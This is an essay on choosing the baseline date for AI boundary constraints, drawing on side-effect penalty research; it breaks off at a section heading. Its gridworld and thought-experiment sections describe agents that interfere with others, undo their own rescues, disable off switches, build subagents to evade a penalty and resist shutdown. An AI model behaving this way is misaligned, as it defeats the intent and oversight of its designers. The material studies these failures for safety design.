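# Fixed, rolling and retroactive baselines for boundary constraints on AI systems

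## What a boundary constraint protects and why it needs a date

A boundary constraint is a rule that forbids an AI system from crossing certain boundaries around people, groups, property or states. Some versions also require the AI to defend those boundaries against others, or to restore them after someone has crossed them. The idea developed in AI safety research from 2022 onwards, among people who wanted a target for very powerful AI that was smaller and easier to specify than all human values.

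But boundaries move. People sell land, wars shift borders, and a fence may stand where it does because an earlier owner moved it outwards. An AI that protects boundaries therefore needs a baseline, which is the state of the world that the rule compares with the actual state to decide whether something has gone wrong. The baseline may be the world on the day the AI was deployed, the world as it is now, or the world at some date before deployment, and the choice determines whose boundary the AI protects. Researchers have argued over a similar choice for side-effect penalties, which deduct from an AI's reward when it changes its surroundings more than its task requires.

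### What counts as a boundary

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch gave the concept its current form. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) defines a boundary as some kind of layer that separates a living system from its environment, physically or cognitively. A cell membrane separates the inside of a cell from the outside, and skin does the same for a person. A fence around a yard separates a family's home from its neighbours, and a national border separates a state from other states or from international waters. "Living system" is meant broadly and includes a country whose government is at odds with itself.

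None of these separations is complete. A cell takes in nutrients and a family opens its gate to guests, but each has a boundary because outside influence passes only through certain channels. In March 2023, Critch described this more briefly as "approximate causal separation" between regions of physical or abstract space, as quoted in Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* calls the mathematical version an approximate directed Markov blanket.

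Critch insists that a boundary is more than a social norm, because the separation exists whether or not the system inside has an opinion about it. That is plainly true of a membrane but less plainly true of a fence. A reader commenting on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) pointed out that property rights and the sovereignty of communities depend on local law and custom and vary widely, so somebody has to choose among several possible lines. The difference matters for dates because a person's skin is in much the same place whichever year the rule refers to, while land and territory change hands. In Critch's account of war, the fighting and the negotiations decide what new boundaries will exist afterwards.

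### Why boundaries and not preferences

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, mainly because outsiders can observe them. In principle, different observers can agree on where a boundary is by measuring how much information passes between two regions, whereas they have to infer preferences from behaviour. Other people also influence preferences, and while Bayes' theorem gives a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, Critch knows of no comparable rule for revising preferences. An AI designed to do what people want, which is a more familiar proposal, would need such a rule because it could otherwise succeed by changing what they want.

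He also gives a reason from bargaining theory. In standard models of negotiation, each party has a fixed fallback if talks fail. In practice, that fallback is worth something only if the other side cannot reach it, and for many people it is their home. A protected boundary keeps the other side out, so people have somewhere to go if they walk away.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and until 2026 directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, became interested in boundaries out of caution. The main question in his *AI Neorealism* (2022) is how to end the period of acute danger from AI without causing a new catastrophe. In his view, this probably doesn't require building an AI that shares everything humans find good and beautiful. In a January 2023 comment, reproduced in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), he called "defend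 the boundaries of existing sentient beings" his favourite target and said it was far less ambitious than human values.

By early 2024 he and Chris Lakin, who writes about boundaries and AI safety, had agreed that the plan was to locate the important boundaries in the world and then protect them. These are mainly the boundaries of humans, to some degree those of animals and plants, and perhaps those of nations and institutions. They expected the plan to capture much, but not all, of what "safety" should mean.

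A reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* sent davidad a list of awkward cases, and his replies show how much a boundary constraint leaves out. He thought that encasing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably crosses a boundary, but that distracting them by talking probably does not. Destroying all their food sources without touching them almost surely does not, and withholding a cure while they die definitely does not, because an omission has no effect to measure. For this reason davidad wanted a handful of separate goals alongside the prohibitions, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. He found advertising harder to classify, and conceded that psychological manipulation was a weak point of the concept.

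### The night-watchman objective

In August 2022 davidad sketched on Twitter a night-watchman AI, a very powerful system whose only task is to keep the peace and protect basic boundaries. The name comes from the night-watchman state of political theory, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. With such a system, he argued, everyone else could safely have an AI of their own, because the night watchman would stop them from going to war. The drawback was that a single failure of the night watchman could be fatal.

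Its objective has two parts for each citizen. Let *v* be the extent to which others violate that citizen's boundaries, counted as zero if there is no violation and as a negative number otherwise. Let *r* be the extent to which the citizen falls short of a basic level of access to natural resources, counted in the same way. The AI's score is that of the worst-off citizen:

score = the minimum, over all citizens, of (*v* + *r*)

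His sentence would also bear a reading on which only the worse of the two numbers counts. On both readings the best possible score is zero, and the AI reaches it only when nobody suffers a violation and nobody lacks the minimum. (Davidad's phrase is "baseline access", where "baseline" means a minimum level and has nothing to do with dates.)

Because the score is the minimum over citizens rather than their sum, the AI cannot make up for a grave violation of one person with small benefits to millions. It also gains nothing by helping the second-worst-off citizen, and a world with one victim scores the same as a world with a thousand equally injured victims.

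The boundary proposals reflect davidad's views from 2022 to 2024, and he has since moved away from this kind of objective. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a January 2026 dialogue with Vals, he rejects optimising any single-number measure of the state of the world. The 2022 formula optimises such a measure. He still expects independent minds to agree on valuing non-coercion. He left the ARIA programme in 2026, and in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, he puts his hopes in coalitions of AIs that are themselves good.

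### Not crossing, defending, restoring

"Respect boundaries" can mean three things of increasing strength.

The weakest version of the rule requires only that the AI itself not cross a boundary. Critch compares a well-behaved AI to an electrician who repairs the wiring when the householder asks but does not sneak in to unplug a heater, even if that would prevent electrical trouble. An AI bound only by this rule could watch one neighbour rob another without breaking it.

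A stronger rule adds a duty to defend boundaries against other people and other AIs. Neyman (2025) describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with this duty in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. If it sees Russia preparing to invade Poland, it warns Russia that the invasion will fail, and if Russia goes ahead, it destroys the weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman would leave ordinary states to deal with individual murders. Davidad also thought a night watchman would need to credibly threaten force, and suggested that perhaps it should only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors.

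The strongest rule requires the AI to restore a boundary after someone has crossed it. It is unclear whether davidad's formula includes this duty, because its wording allows a violation to be either a lasting condition or an event. If a violation is a lasting condition, like the occupation of a field, the score stays below zero until the occupier leaves, so the AI has a reason to remove him. If it is an event, it ends once the boundary has been crossed, and the AI has nothing to repair.

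All three strengths of boundary constraint need a date. An AI that must not trespass has to know whose field it is about to enter. When a farmer tries to retake a field that a neighbour seized ten years ago, an AI with a duty of defence has to decide which of them is the attacker. An AI with a duty to restore has to know which earlier state to restore.

### Three rules for the date

A fixed baseline protects boundaries as they stood on the day of deployment. A rolling baseline protects them as they stand at each moment. A retroactive baseline protects them as they stood on a chosen date before deployment.

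Boundary proposals seldom say which baseline they intend. Critch says an AI does "too much" when it violates the boundaries of an "existing" living system, and davidad similarly refers to "existing sentient beings". In both phrases, "existing" dates the beings but leaves the date of their boundaries unspecified. Neyman would stop invasions of sovereign states but doesn't say which date's borders count. He allows that the great powers might demand an exception for Taiwan, which would leave the hardest case to bargaining. One reader of his proposal suggested "present property rights" plus a ban on war as everyone's fallback on Earth, but "present" could mean the day the AI starts work or any later day on which someone asks.

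The strongest hint of a rolling baseline is in davidad's answer about the concrete. He wrote that if the person inside is already effectively a prisoner, adding more concrete makes no further difference. His test compares an act with how things would otherwise have been, and the person would have been imprisoned anyway. This reading is a reconstruction, since he was discussing what counts as a crossing, not dates.

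### Ten plots of land

A small example shows how the three rules differ. A valley has ten plots. In year 0, Ana holds plots 1 to 6 and Ben holds plots 7 to 10. The table shows how many plots each person holds after each event.

| Year | Event | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting position | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Ben seizes plots 5 and 6 from Ana | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | Ana sells plot 4 to Cleo | 3 | 6 | 1 |
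| 10 | The AI begins work | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 12 | Ben gives plot 10 to Cleo | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 14 | Ben takes plot 3 from Ana, and the AI fails to stop him | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Two of the four transfers are wrongs (years 5 and 14) and two are free exchanges (years 8 and 12). Suppose the AI has no transfer rule, meaning no rule that moves a protected boundary when the owner consents to a sale or gift. The three baselines then protect different holdings in year 15. A baseline "keeps" a transfer if it protects the new holder and "cancels" it if it protects the old one.

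| In year 15 | Fixed | Rolling | Retroactive to year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's protected plots | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben's protected plots | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Cleo's protected plots | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Seizure, year 5 | kept | kept | cancelled |
| Sale, year 8 | kept | kept | cancelled |
| Gift, year 12 | cancelled | kept | cancelled |
| Seizure, year 14 | cancelled | kept | cancelled |

The fixed baseline gets two of the four cases right. It returns plot 3 to Ana and leaves Cleo the plot she bought, but it also lets Ben keep what he first seized and treats his gift to Cleo as though she had stolen it. Ben gets six plots under both the fixed and the rolling baseline, but the fixed one assigns him plot 10, which he gave away, while the rolling one assigns him plot 3, which he took.

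Under the rolling baseline, both free exchanges and both seizures stand. Until Ben took plot 3, the rule protected Ana's hold on it, and the AI should have stopped him. Once he has it, the rule protects his hold, and Ana would cross a boundary by taking the plot back. A duty to restore boundaries doesn't help unless the AI keeps some record of earlier ones, because the rule no longer protects the boundary that would be restored. Letting every free exchange stand is also risky on a larger scale. One threat in *AI Neorealism* is an AI that acquires nearly all the means of production through a long series of individually innocent transactions, and a rolling baseline would let each of them stand.

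The retroactive baseline undoes both of Ben's seizures, along with both voluntary exchanges. Ana gets back plot 4, even though Cleo paid her for it, and Cleo is left with nothing.

The harm done by the cancelled exchanges depends on how strong the rule is. Under the fixed baseline, if the AI only has to keep off protected land itself, Cleo can farm plot 10 undisturbed. If the AI has a duty to defend the land, it would have to treat her as an intruder on a plot that Ben gave her. If it has a duty to restore the land, it would have to return the plot to Ben.

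Davidad's formula can be used to quantify the differences. Each protected plot in someone else's hands counts as a violation of −1, leaving out the resource term for now. In year 15, the score under the rolling baseline is 0, although Ben has robbed Ana twice. Under the fixed baseline, the score is −1, and returning plot 3 to Ana does not improve it, because the plot Ben gave away still counts as a violation against him. Under the retroactive baseline, the score is −4, because Ana is four plots short.

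If the resource term now requires at least one plot per person, and a missing plot has the same weight in both terms, the two terms can never both reach zero under the retroactive baseline. Ana and Ben own all ten plots, so either Cleo has no plot or one of the owners doesn't get all their plots back.

Moving the baseline date changes which transfers a rule cancels, but it doesn't make the rule better at distinguishing theft from sale. A retroactive baseline set at year 6 would protect four plots for Ana, six for Ben and none for Cleo, so it would let Ben's first seizure stand and cancel Ana's sale. A retroactive baseline set at year 9 would protect the same holdings as the fixed baseline. The fixed baseline depends on when the AI happens to start. If it had started in year 4, it would have protected all six of Ana's original plots, and Ben's first seizure would have been a crossing for the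 AI to prevent.

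## The dispute over baselines in side-effect penalties

Researchers who study side effects faced the baseline problem several years before the first boundary proposals. To measure how much an AI had disturbed its surroundings, they had to decide what the undisturbed world would look like. They tested their answers in tiny simulated worlds, where they could easily see what behaviour each baseline produced.

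### A deduction for unnecessary change

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the designer's reward usually covers only the task. If the agent earns reward for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path, it breaks the vase. The designer could add a deduction for broken vases, but would then have to think of every other object in the room. A side-effect penalty replaces that list with one general deduction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract it from the task reward:

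penalised reward = *r*(*s*, *a*) − β · *d*(state; baseline)

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *d* measures how far the resulting state deviates from the baseline state, and β is the weight of the penalty. A weighted penalty can allow changes that the task requires. An absolute ban on irreversible actions would prevent the agent from making an omelette, however high the reward, because that requires breaking eggs. Under a penalty of moderate weight, the agent breaks the eggs because the omelette is worth more than the penalty, but it walks around the vase because the shortcut saves only a little time.

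The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action. A designer can record the starting state, but both inaction baselines are predictions about events that didn't happen.

In simulations, "doing nothing" is a special action, the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein brought the comparison with inaction into the field in 2017, but they meant something broader, a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Alexander Turner and his co-authors later introduced the stepwise version of the comparison.

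Turner reads each baseline as an assumption about how people have arranged their surroundings. The starting-state baseline fits if they have already put things where they want them. The inaction baseline fits if they have started processes that will bring about what they want, and the stepwise inaction baseline fits if they keep adjusting things in response to the agent.

### Measuring the deviation

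Krakovna and colleagues combined these baselines with three measures of deviation. The simplest, unreachability, measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum once the agent has done anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than the penalty for breaking one.

Relative reachability avoids the ceiling by looking at every state the agent might want to reach, not only the baseline state:

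*d* = the average, over all states *x*, of max(*R*(baseline; *x*) − *R*(current; *x*), 0)

*R*(*y*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *y*. In a world without chance events, it equals γⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount between 0 and 1, or 0 if there is no route. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a state with an intact vase is two steps from the baseline, so its reachability from there is 0.81. If the agent has smashed the vase beyond repair, the state's reachability from the current state is 0, and it adds 0.81 to the total before averaging. If the agent could glue the vase together and reach the state in ten steps, its reachability is about 0.35, and it adds only about 0.46.

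Turner's attainable utility measure generalises the idea from states to goals. The designer picks a set of extra reward functions, which can be random, and *d* is the average change in the reward the agent could collect under each one. This measure counts gains in ability as well as losses, while relative reachability in its usual form counts only losses. Both measure what the agent itself can still do, which matters for Armstrong's objection below.

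### The gridworld study

The experiments, from 2018 and 2019, used tabular Q-learning, a simple method that stores an estimated value for every action in every state and so works only in worlds of a few squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, reducing exploration over the first 9,000 and stopping it for the last 1,000, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score for what the designer wanted. They also gave the agents a perfect model of what a no-op would lead to. These favourable conditions make it hard to blame a failure on poor tuning.

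The Sushi world is a restaurant with a conveyor belt. A dish moves one square at each step, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has the unrelated task of reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. The starting-state baseline includes the uneaten dish. When the person eats it, every state that involves the dish becomes unreachable and the agent is penalized, so the agent knocks the dish off the belt first. This is called interference: an AI prevents changes made by others or by nature because they move the world away from the baseline.

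In the Vase world, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the inaction baseline counts the rescued vase as a deviation for the rest of the 20-step episode. The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward and then puts it back on the belt to break. This is offsetting, meaning that an AI undoes the effects of its own actions to return the world to the baseline. Because the agent has already collected the reward and loses none of it by moving, even a small penalty at each step is enough to make it put the vase back.

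In a third environment, a box blocks the way to the goal, and an agent that takes the shortest path pushes the box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. The table shows which bad behaviour appeared under each baseline.

| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: takes the food away | under relative reachability and attainable utility | never | never |
| Vase: puts the vase back | never | in five of eight variants, and sometimes in a sixth | never |
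| Box: wedges the box in the corner | under unreachability | under unreachability | under unreachability |

Unreachability did not produce interference in the Sushi world because the agent can never restore the exact starting state there, with or without the dish. The penalty is therefore at its maximum throughout, so the agent gains nothing by taking the food. Krakovna, then a research scientist at DeepMind, described this as an artefact of the toy world in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast.

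Two variants with the inaction baseline avoided offsetting. Both were undiscounted, meaning they ignored how long a route takes, and neither penalized the agent for gaining options. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so these variants did not penalize the rescue and the agent had nothing to offset. Discounted attainable utility that counted only losses gave mixed results, probably because the learning had not fully converged. The Box failures came from the ceiling on unreachability, not from the baseline.

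Stepwise inaction was the only baseline that avoided both interference and offsetting under every measure. The plain inaction baseline also avoided both when paired with undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses, but the undiscounted measure ignores every reversible change.

Another test let the agent disable its off switch. With the starting-state baseline, no variant did so. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise results for this test because their method of computing the stepwise baseline did not work there. In Turner's experiments, the stepwise agent left the switch alone only if the penalty counted gains and looked several steps ahead.

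### A definition of interference

Krakovna said on AXRP that for a while she could explain interference only by example. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gave a definition based on removing the task reward. A side-effect term creates an incentive to interfere if some policy scores better than doing nothing on that term alone.

Their own side-effect term is a bonus where earlier work used a deduction. A broken vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it, so the agent earns more if it could still complete a range of possible future tasks. Without a baseline, this bonus fails the definition in a world of just two states. The world starts in *x*₀. If the agent does nothing, the world moves to *x*₁ and can never return, but the agent can also hold it in *x*₀. Let *F*(0) and *F*(1) be the probabilities that the future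 task will ask for *x*₀ or *x*₁. The agent does better by holding the world in place whenever

*F*(0) > (1 − γ) · *F*(1)

With γ at 0.99, the agent lets the world change only if the future task is at least a hundred times as likely to require the new state as the old one. This is because *x*₁ can be reached from *x*₀ but *x*₀ can't be reached from *x*₁, so stopping the change keeps both options open. An agent that values open options will tend to resist any irreversible change, whoever makes it.

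To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues count a future task only if a reference agent that had done nothing since the start could also complete it. They proved that, in worlds without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere. In the Sushi world, the agent took the food in every episode without this comparison and in none with it. A neural-network approximation, which scales to larger worlds, reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

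Chance events remain a difficulty. Suppose someone who walks into the room will knock over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let the vase break when this was going to happen anyway, and should not cause the break otherwise. It cannot use an average over all ten cases to tell which situation it is in. It would need to know what this particular person was about to do, and it is unclear how it could learn this outside a simulation.

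### Effects that arrive late

After the gridworld study, Krakovna thought stepwise inaction was clearly the better choice. She later changed her mind because of delayed effects.

The stepwise inaction baseline restarts from the latest state at each step, so it includes any effects the agent has already set in motion. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and the comparison shows little damage. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its last action. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates two futures where it does nothing more, one starting from the state after its action and the other from the state in which it skipped the action. The vase shatters only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalized when it drops the vase.

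Rollouts penalize the agent for starting a delayed effect but give it no reason to stop the effect afterwards. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues illustrates this with an agent that must open its front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent receives the full penalty. One step later, the open door and the coming breakage are part of the baseline. Leaving the door open adds no penalty, while closing it takes an extra step and cannot undo the earlier penalty, so the agent goes shopping and the vase breaks. Under the inaction baseline, the agent would still be at home with the door closed and the vase intact. Closing the door therefore brings the world back towards the baseline, and the agent avoids the penalty for breaking the vase.

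Krakovna's red-light example has the same structure with more at stake. A car has to drive from A to B along a straight road, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent intervenes. Under a rolling baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Hitting the pedestrian then becomes the default outcome, so the agent would probably be penalized for braking. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to stop because it compares the outcome with one in which the car never left A and the pedestrian is alive.

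These examples changed how Krakovna thought about offsetting, because closing the door and braking are both cases of it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish desirable from undesirable offsetting by whether the effect is a means to the task's goal or the goal itself. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should undo its effects. The goal of the rescue is an intact vase, so the agent should leave it intact. The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, while the inaction baseline creates an incentive for both.

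Doing nothing may also be a poor standard. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash within seconds. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that an agent under the stepwise inaction baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilt it anyway. Turner blames the definition of inaction and would keep the stepwise comparison but use a more sensible default, such as following the road. Someone would then have to write that default for every task. Lindner and colleagues add that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. They also point out that the usual rollouts assume the agent freezes after its current action, so an agent deciding whether to jump cannot take its landing into account.

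### An agent that restricts itself

Armstrong also objected that the stepwise inaction baseline makes an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it would give up reward now to restrict what it can do later, even though nothing outside it calls for the restriction. Anyone able to provide such restrictions could then collect reward from the agent and give it nothing useful in return.

His example is a robot in a grid with a blue and a red button. The robot earns its task reward at the blue button. The penalty uses attainable utility with a single extra goal, reaching the red button, although the robot has no interest in going there. From *n* squares away, the red button is worth γⁿ to an agent that wanted it, so a step that changes the distance from *n* to *m* costs |γⁿ − γᵐ|. Both the robot's starting point and the blue button are seven squares from the red one, but the direct path between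 them passes within three. Going in and coming out again costs

2 · (γ³ − γ⁷)

before the weight β. A long detour avoids the near approach but delays the reward. Now suppose that the robot can disable its own ability to move south, towards the red button, for a number of turns. It pays one penalty for the change and can then walk straight past, because being near a button it cannot reach makes no difference to the measure. If the penalty weighs enough, the robot prefers this to either route and also to staying where it is. It has given up a move that it was never going to make.

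Armstrong first presented this as a fault of the stepwise inaction baseline, but the trick also works under the starting-state and inaction baselines. In a follow-up, he traced it to the deviation measure *d*, which depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so removing actions changes the score. If *d* depended only on the state of the world, an agent would have no such reason to restrict itself under any of the three baselines. This only partly reassured him, because an agent could achieve the same result by entering a state where the unwanted move has no effect. Dynamic inconsistency is therefore a serious objection to attainable utility but a weak reason to prefer one baseline to another.

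The stepwise inaction baseline has a related weakness that does come from the baseline. In worlds without chance events, the future-task bonus equals the average reachability of all states from the baseline, minus the relative-reachability deviation. The agent cannot affect this average if the baseline is the starting state or the result of doing nothing since the start. But each stepwise baseline branches off from a state that the agent helped to bring about. By taking the sushi off the belt, the agent makes more states reachable from all later baselines and earns a larger bonus. The agent therefore interferes under the stepwise baseline, which had avoided interference in the 2018 study.

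### Krakovna's return to the inaction baseline

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues recommended running the inaction comparison from the start of the episode. This handles the door and red-light cases, but it again gives the agent an incentive to return the rescued vase to the belt. They proposed fixing this through the task reward. In the original Vase world, the agent earns 50 once, for taking the vase off the belt, and loses nothing if the vase breaks later. If it instead earned reward in every state where the vase is intact, it would lose future reward by putting the vase back. Krakovna describes the task reward as covering what the agent should achieve and the penalty as covering what it should leave alone.

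Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in the first version of the Vase world, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again to collect the original reward repeatedly. She stopped this by arranging the world so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

Lindner and colleagues object to rewarding the completed state for three reasons. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that happens after the task is done. Many tasks have no completed state and give reward gradually. And an agent that goes on earning reward after finishing has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. They conclude that offsetting remains an unsolved problem and that the field needs a new baseline. They suggest drawing a causal graph of the task and forbidding the agent to undo anything downstream of the goal, while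 allowing it to undo everything else. So far they can do this only for tasks with a definite goal.

Krakovna also offered a hybrid for cases where the designer cannot reward the completed state. The agent uses the inaction baseline, but the comparison restarts from the current state whenever it receives a task reward. Once it has collected the reward for the vase, "doing nothing" means leaving the vase where it is, so offsetting no longer reduces the penalty. No reward arrives between opening the door and closing it, so the door is still closed in the baseline and the agent still has a reason to close it. The hybrid needs rewards that arrive rarely and only for real achievements, because a reward for partial progress would also reset the comparison. It also needs a rollout at each reset. Otherwise, if the agent reached the store with the door still open, its new baseline would include the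 open door.

By 2021 Krakovna was also dissatisfied with resetting the baseline at task completion, which she called "a bit hacky" on AXRP. She described a further problem with plain inaction. If an agent works in the world for years, the world in which it never acted diverges so far from the actual one that the comparison seems irrelevant. The result also depends on how much time has passed since the start. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked about tasks whose value lies in their consequences, such as finding a cure for cancer, which lets people live longer and do things they otherwise couldn't. Krakovna agreed that it would be hard to write all those consequences into a task reward and to separate them from side effects, such as pollution from a new power plant. She considered the choice of baseline an open question and thought it might have no elegant answer.

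### Comparing with the current state

In a discussion of the red-light example, a reader suggested comparing each possible next state with the agent's current state. The pedestrian is currently alive, so hitting him would be a large change and braking a small one. Turner replied that he liked the idea and kept coming back to it, but that it strongly rewards avoiding shutdown. A running agent would lose almost all its options if it let someone switch it off. That would be an enormous change from its current state, so the agent would receive a heavy penalty for allowing it.

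Comparing the next state with the current one would also bring back interference. When the person at the end of the belt eats the sushi, fewer options remain, so the agent could avoid a penalty by stopping the person. Comparing the next state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its action removes this incentive, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the same comparison fails in the red-light example, because the collision would also have happened without the agent's action.

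### Baselines for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on side effects uses several baselines and has not settled the dispute. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that older work usually compares with a scenario in which the agent takes no action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers all three baselines and chooses stepwise inaction for the reasons given in the gridworld study. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also compare one action at a time, but against a conservative action that the designer names for each situation, such as deferring to a person. This avoids assuming that doing nothing is safe.

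*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished agents. Few have trained agents with a penalty for side effects. An evaluator can compare the whole record of what an agent did with what the user allowed.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has an initial state and an authorisation set, which lists the changes that the user's request permits. A program replays all the agent's changes in order on the initial state to check whether the task succeeded, and marks any change outside the authorisation set as collateral damage. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a series, cancelling the whole series is collateral damage. Across 2,211 runs by eleven models, 15.2%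 included an unauthorised change. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included one, and a check on the goal alone would have passed these runs.

Only the agent changes anything during a run of this benchmark, so the starting state is also the inaction baseline and interference cannot arise. Offsetting gains the agent nothing, because the program checks the list of changes as well as the final state. An agent that sends a ticket to the wrong queue and then moves it back has still made an unauthorised change. The hard part is now writing an authorisation set for every task, rather than choosing a baseline. Each set is presented as an explicit default that others can inspect and dispute, not as the one correct boundary.

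In a test of agents for business software, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) uses tasks that only ask for information, so any change is unrequested. An agent using a command line made changes on 9 of 465 tasks, and one using ready-made tools did so on 2 of 466. The paper argues that a proper test for side effects should check that everything the task did not mention is unchanged.

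*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes an experimental file system that shows an agent which files each command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot until the user commits the changes. The designers tested the system on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In some of them, the agent inspected the damage and accepted it as part of the job, but the changes still needed the user's approval. Like Krakovna's hybrid, the system moves the baseline only at certain events, though it uses the user's consent instead of a reward.

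### From side effects to dates

The starting-state baseline corresponds to the fixed baseline for boundaries, since both refer to the world on the day the AI began. In the valley of ten plots, Ben gives a plot to Cleo and seizes plot 3 from Ana after the AI starts work. Suppose a side-effect penalty deducts one point for every plot whose holder differs from the baseline. Under the starting-state baseline, the AI loses one point for allowing the gift and one for allowing the seizure, so it has as much reason to prevent the gift as the seizure.

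In side-effect research, preventing someone from eating a meal or seizing a field would count as interference, and therefore as a fault. But an AI whose boundary constraint includes a duty to defend is meant to prevent the seizure. The Sushi result therefore counts against a fixed baseline only when people are entitled to make the change, such as by eating a meal or giving away a field.

Stepwise inaction is close to the rolling baseline because both make each change, including Ben's seizure, part of the baseline as soon as it happens. The rolling baseline also has a version of the open-door problem. If the AI itself moves a fence by mistake, the new line becomes the reference, and the AI has no reason to move the fence back.

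A rolling baseline and a stepwise penalty differ while a crossing is still under way. Under a rolling baseline, an AI with a duty to defend should stop Ben as he walks towards plot 3. A stepwise penalty compares each action with doing nothing. If the AI does nothing, Ben takes the plot, so letting him take it incurs no penalty and stopping him incurs a penalty of one point. The stepwise comparison therefore suits a rule that only forbids the AI to cross boundaries itself. Davidad's remark that more concrete makes no difference to a prisoner also compares acting with not acting. A rolling baseline that includes defence is closer to a comparison with the current state. Turner's objection to that comparison only partly applies here, because it depends on a measure of the AI's own options, while a boundary constraint measures what happens to other people's boundaries. An AI that expected crossings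 to follow once it was switched off would still have a reason to resist being switched off.

The inaction baseline is the history that would have unfolded if the AI had never acted. It is not fixed to a date, because other people in that history continue to buy, sell and steal. Applied to boundaries, it would protect whatever people would have held without the AI.

The retroactive baseline has no direct counterpart among side-effect penalties, which are meant to penalize an agent for its own effects. An agent has no effects from before it started. If a designer used an earlier state as the baseline anyway, the agent would be penalized from its first step for changes other people had made, and it could reduce the penalty only by reversing them.

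## The case for protecting boundaries as they stood at deployment

The main attraction of a fixed baseline is that nothing the AI does after deployment can change who held what on the day it was deployed. The boundary proposals do not defend a fixed baseline by name, so this section reconstructs the case for one, mostly from work on side-effect penalties and on agreements between rival states.

### A reference the AI cannot move

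Under a rolling baseline, the AI's own acts help set the standard for its later acts. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong describes how a capable agent could exploit the same weakness in a stepwise penalty, which compares the actual world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its last action. The agent builds a subagent, a second machine that pursues the same task, and then does nothing itself. Skipping the agent's last action would now make no difference, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. The agent cannot avoid the penalty this way if the baseline is fixed at the start, because that baseline does not depend on anything the agent has done.

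A reader objected that the usual rollouts could penalize the agent when it builds the subagent. But if that is the only penalty, building the subagent might still leave the agent better off than any safe way of doing the task.

Armstrong's point concerns the inaction baseline, but it also applies to a baseline fixed at a recorded date, which is just as independent of the agent's acts. The comparison must use facts about the world and not the agent's own abilities, and boundary constraints do this because they concern facts such as who holds each plot. Suppose the AI in the valley builds a second AI, which takes plot 3 from Ana. A rolling baseline then protects the second AI's hold on the plot. A fixed baseline still lists the plot as Ana's, so an AI with a duty to restore boundaries has to return it to her.

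The AI could still tamper with the stored record, so a fixed date is only useful if other parties keep copies.

### A record that outsiders can check

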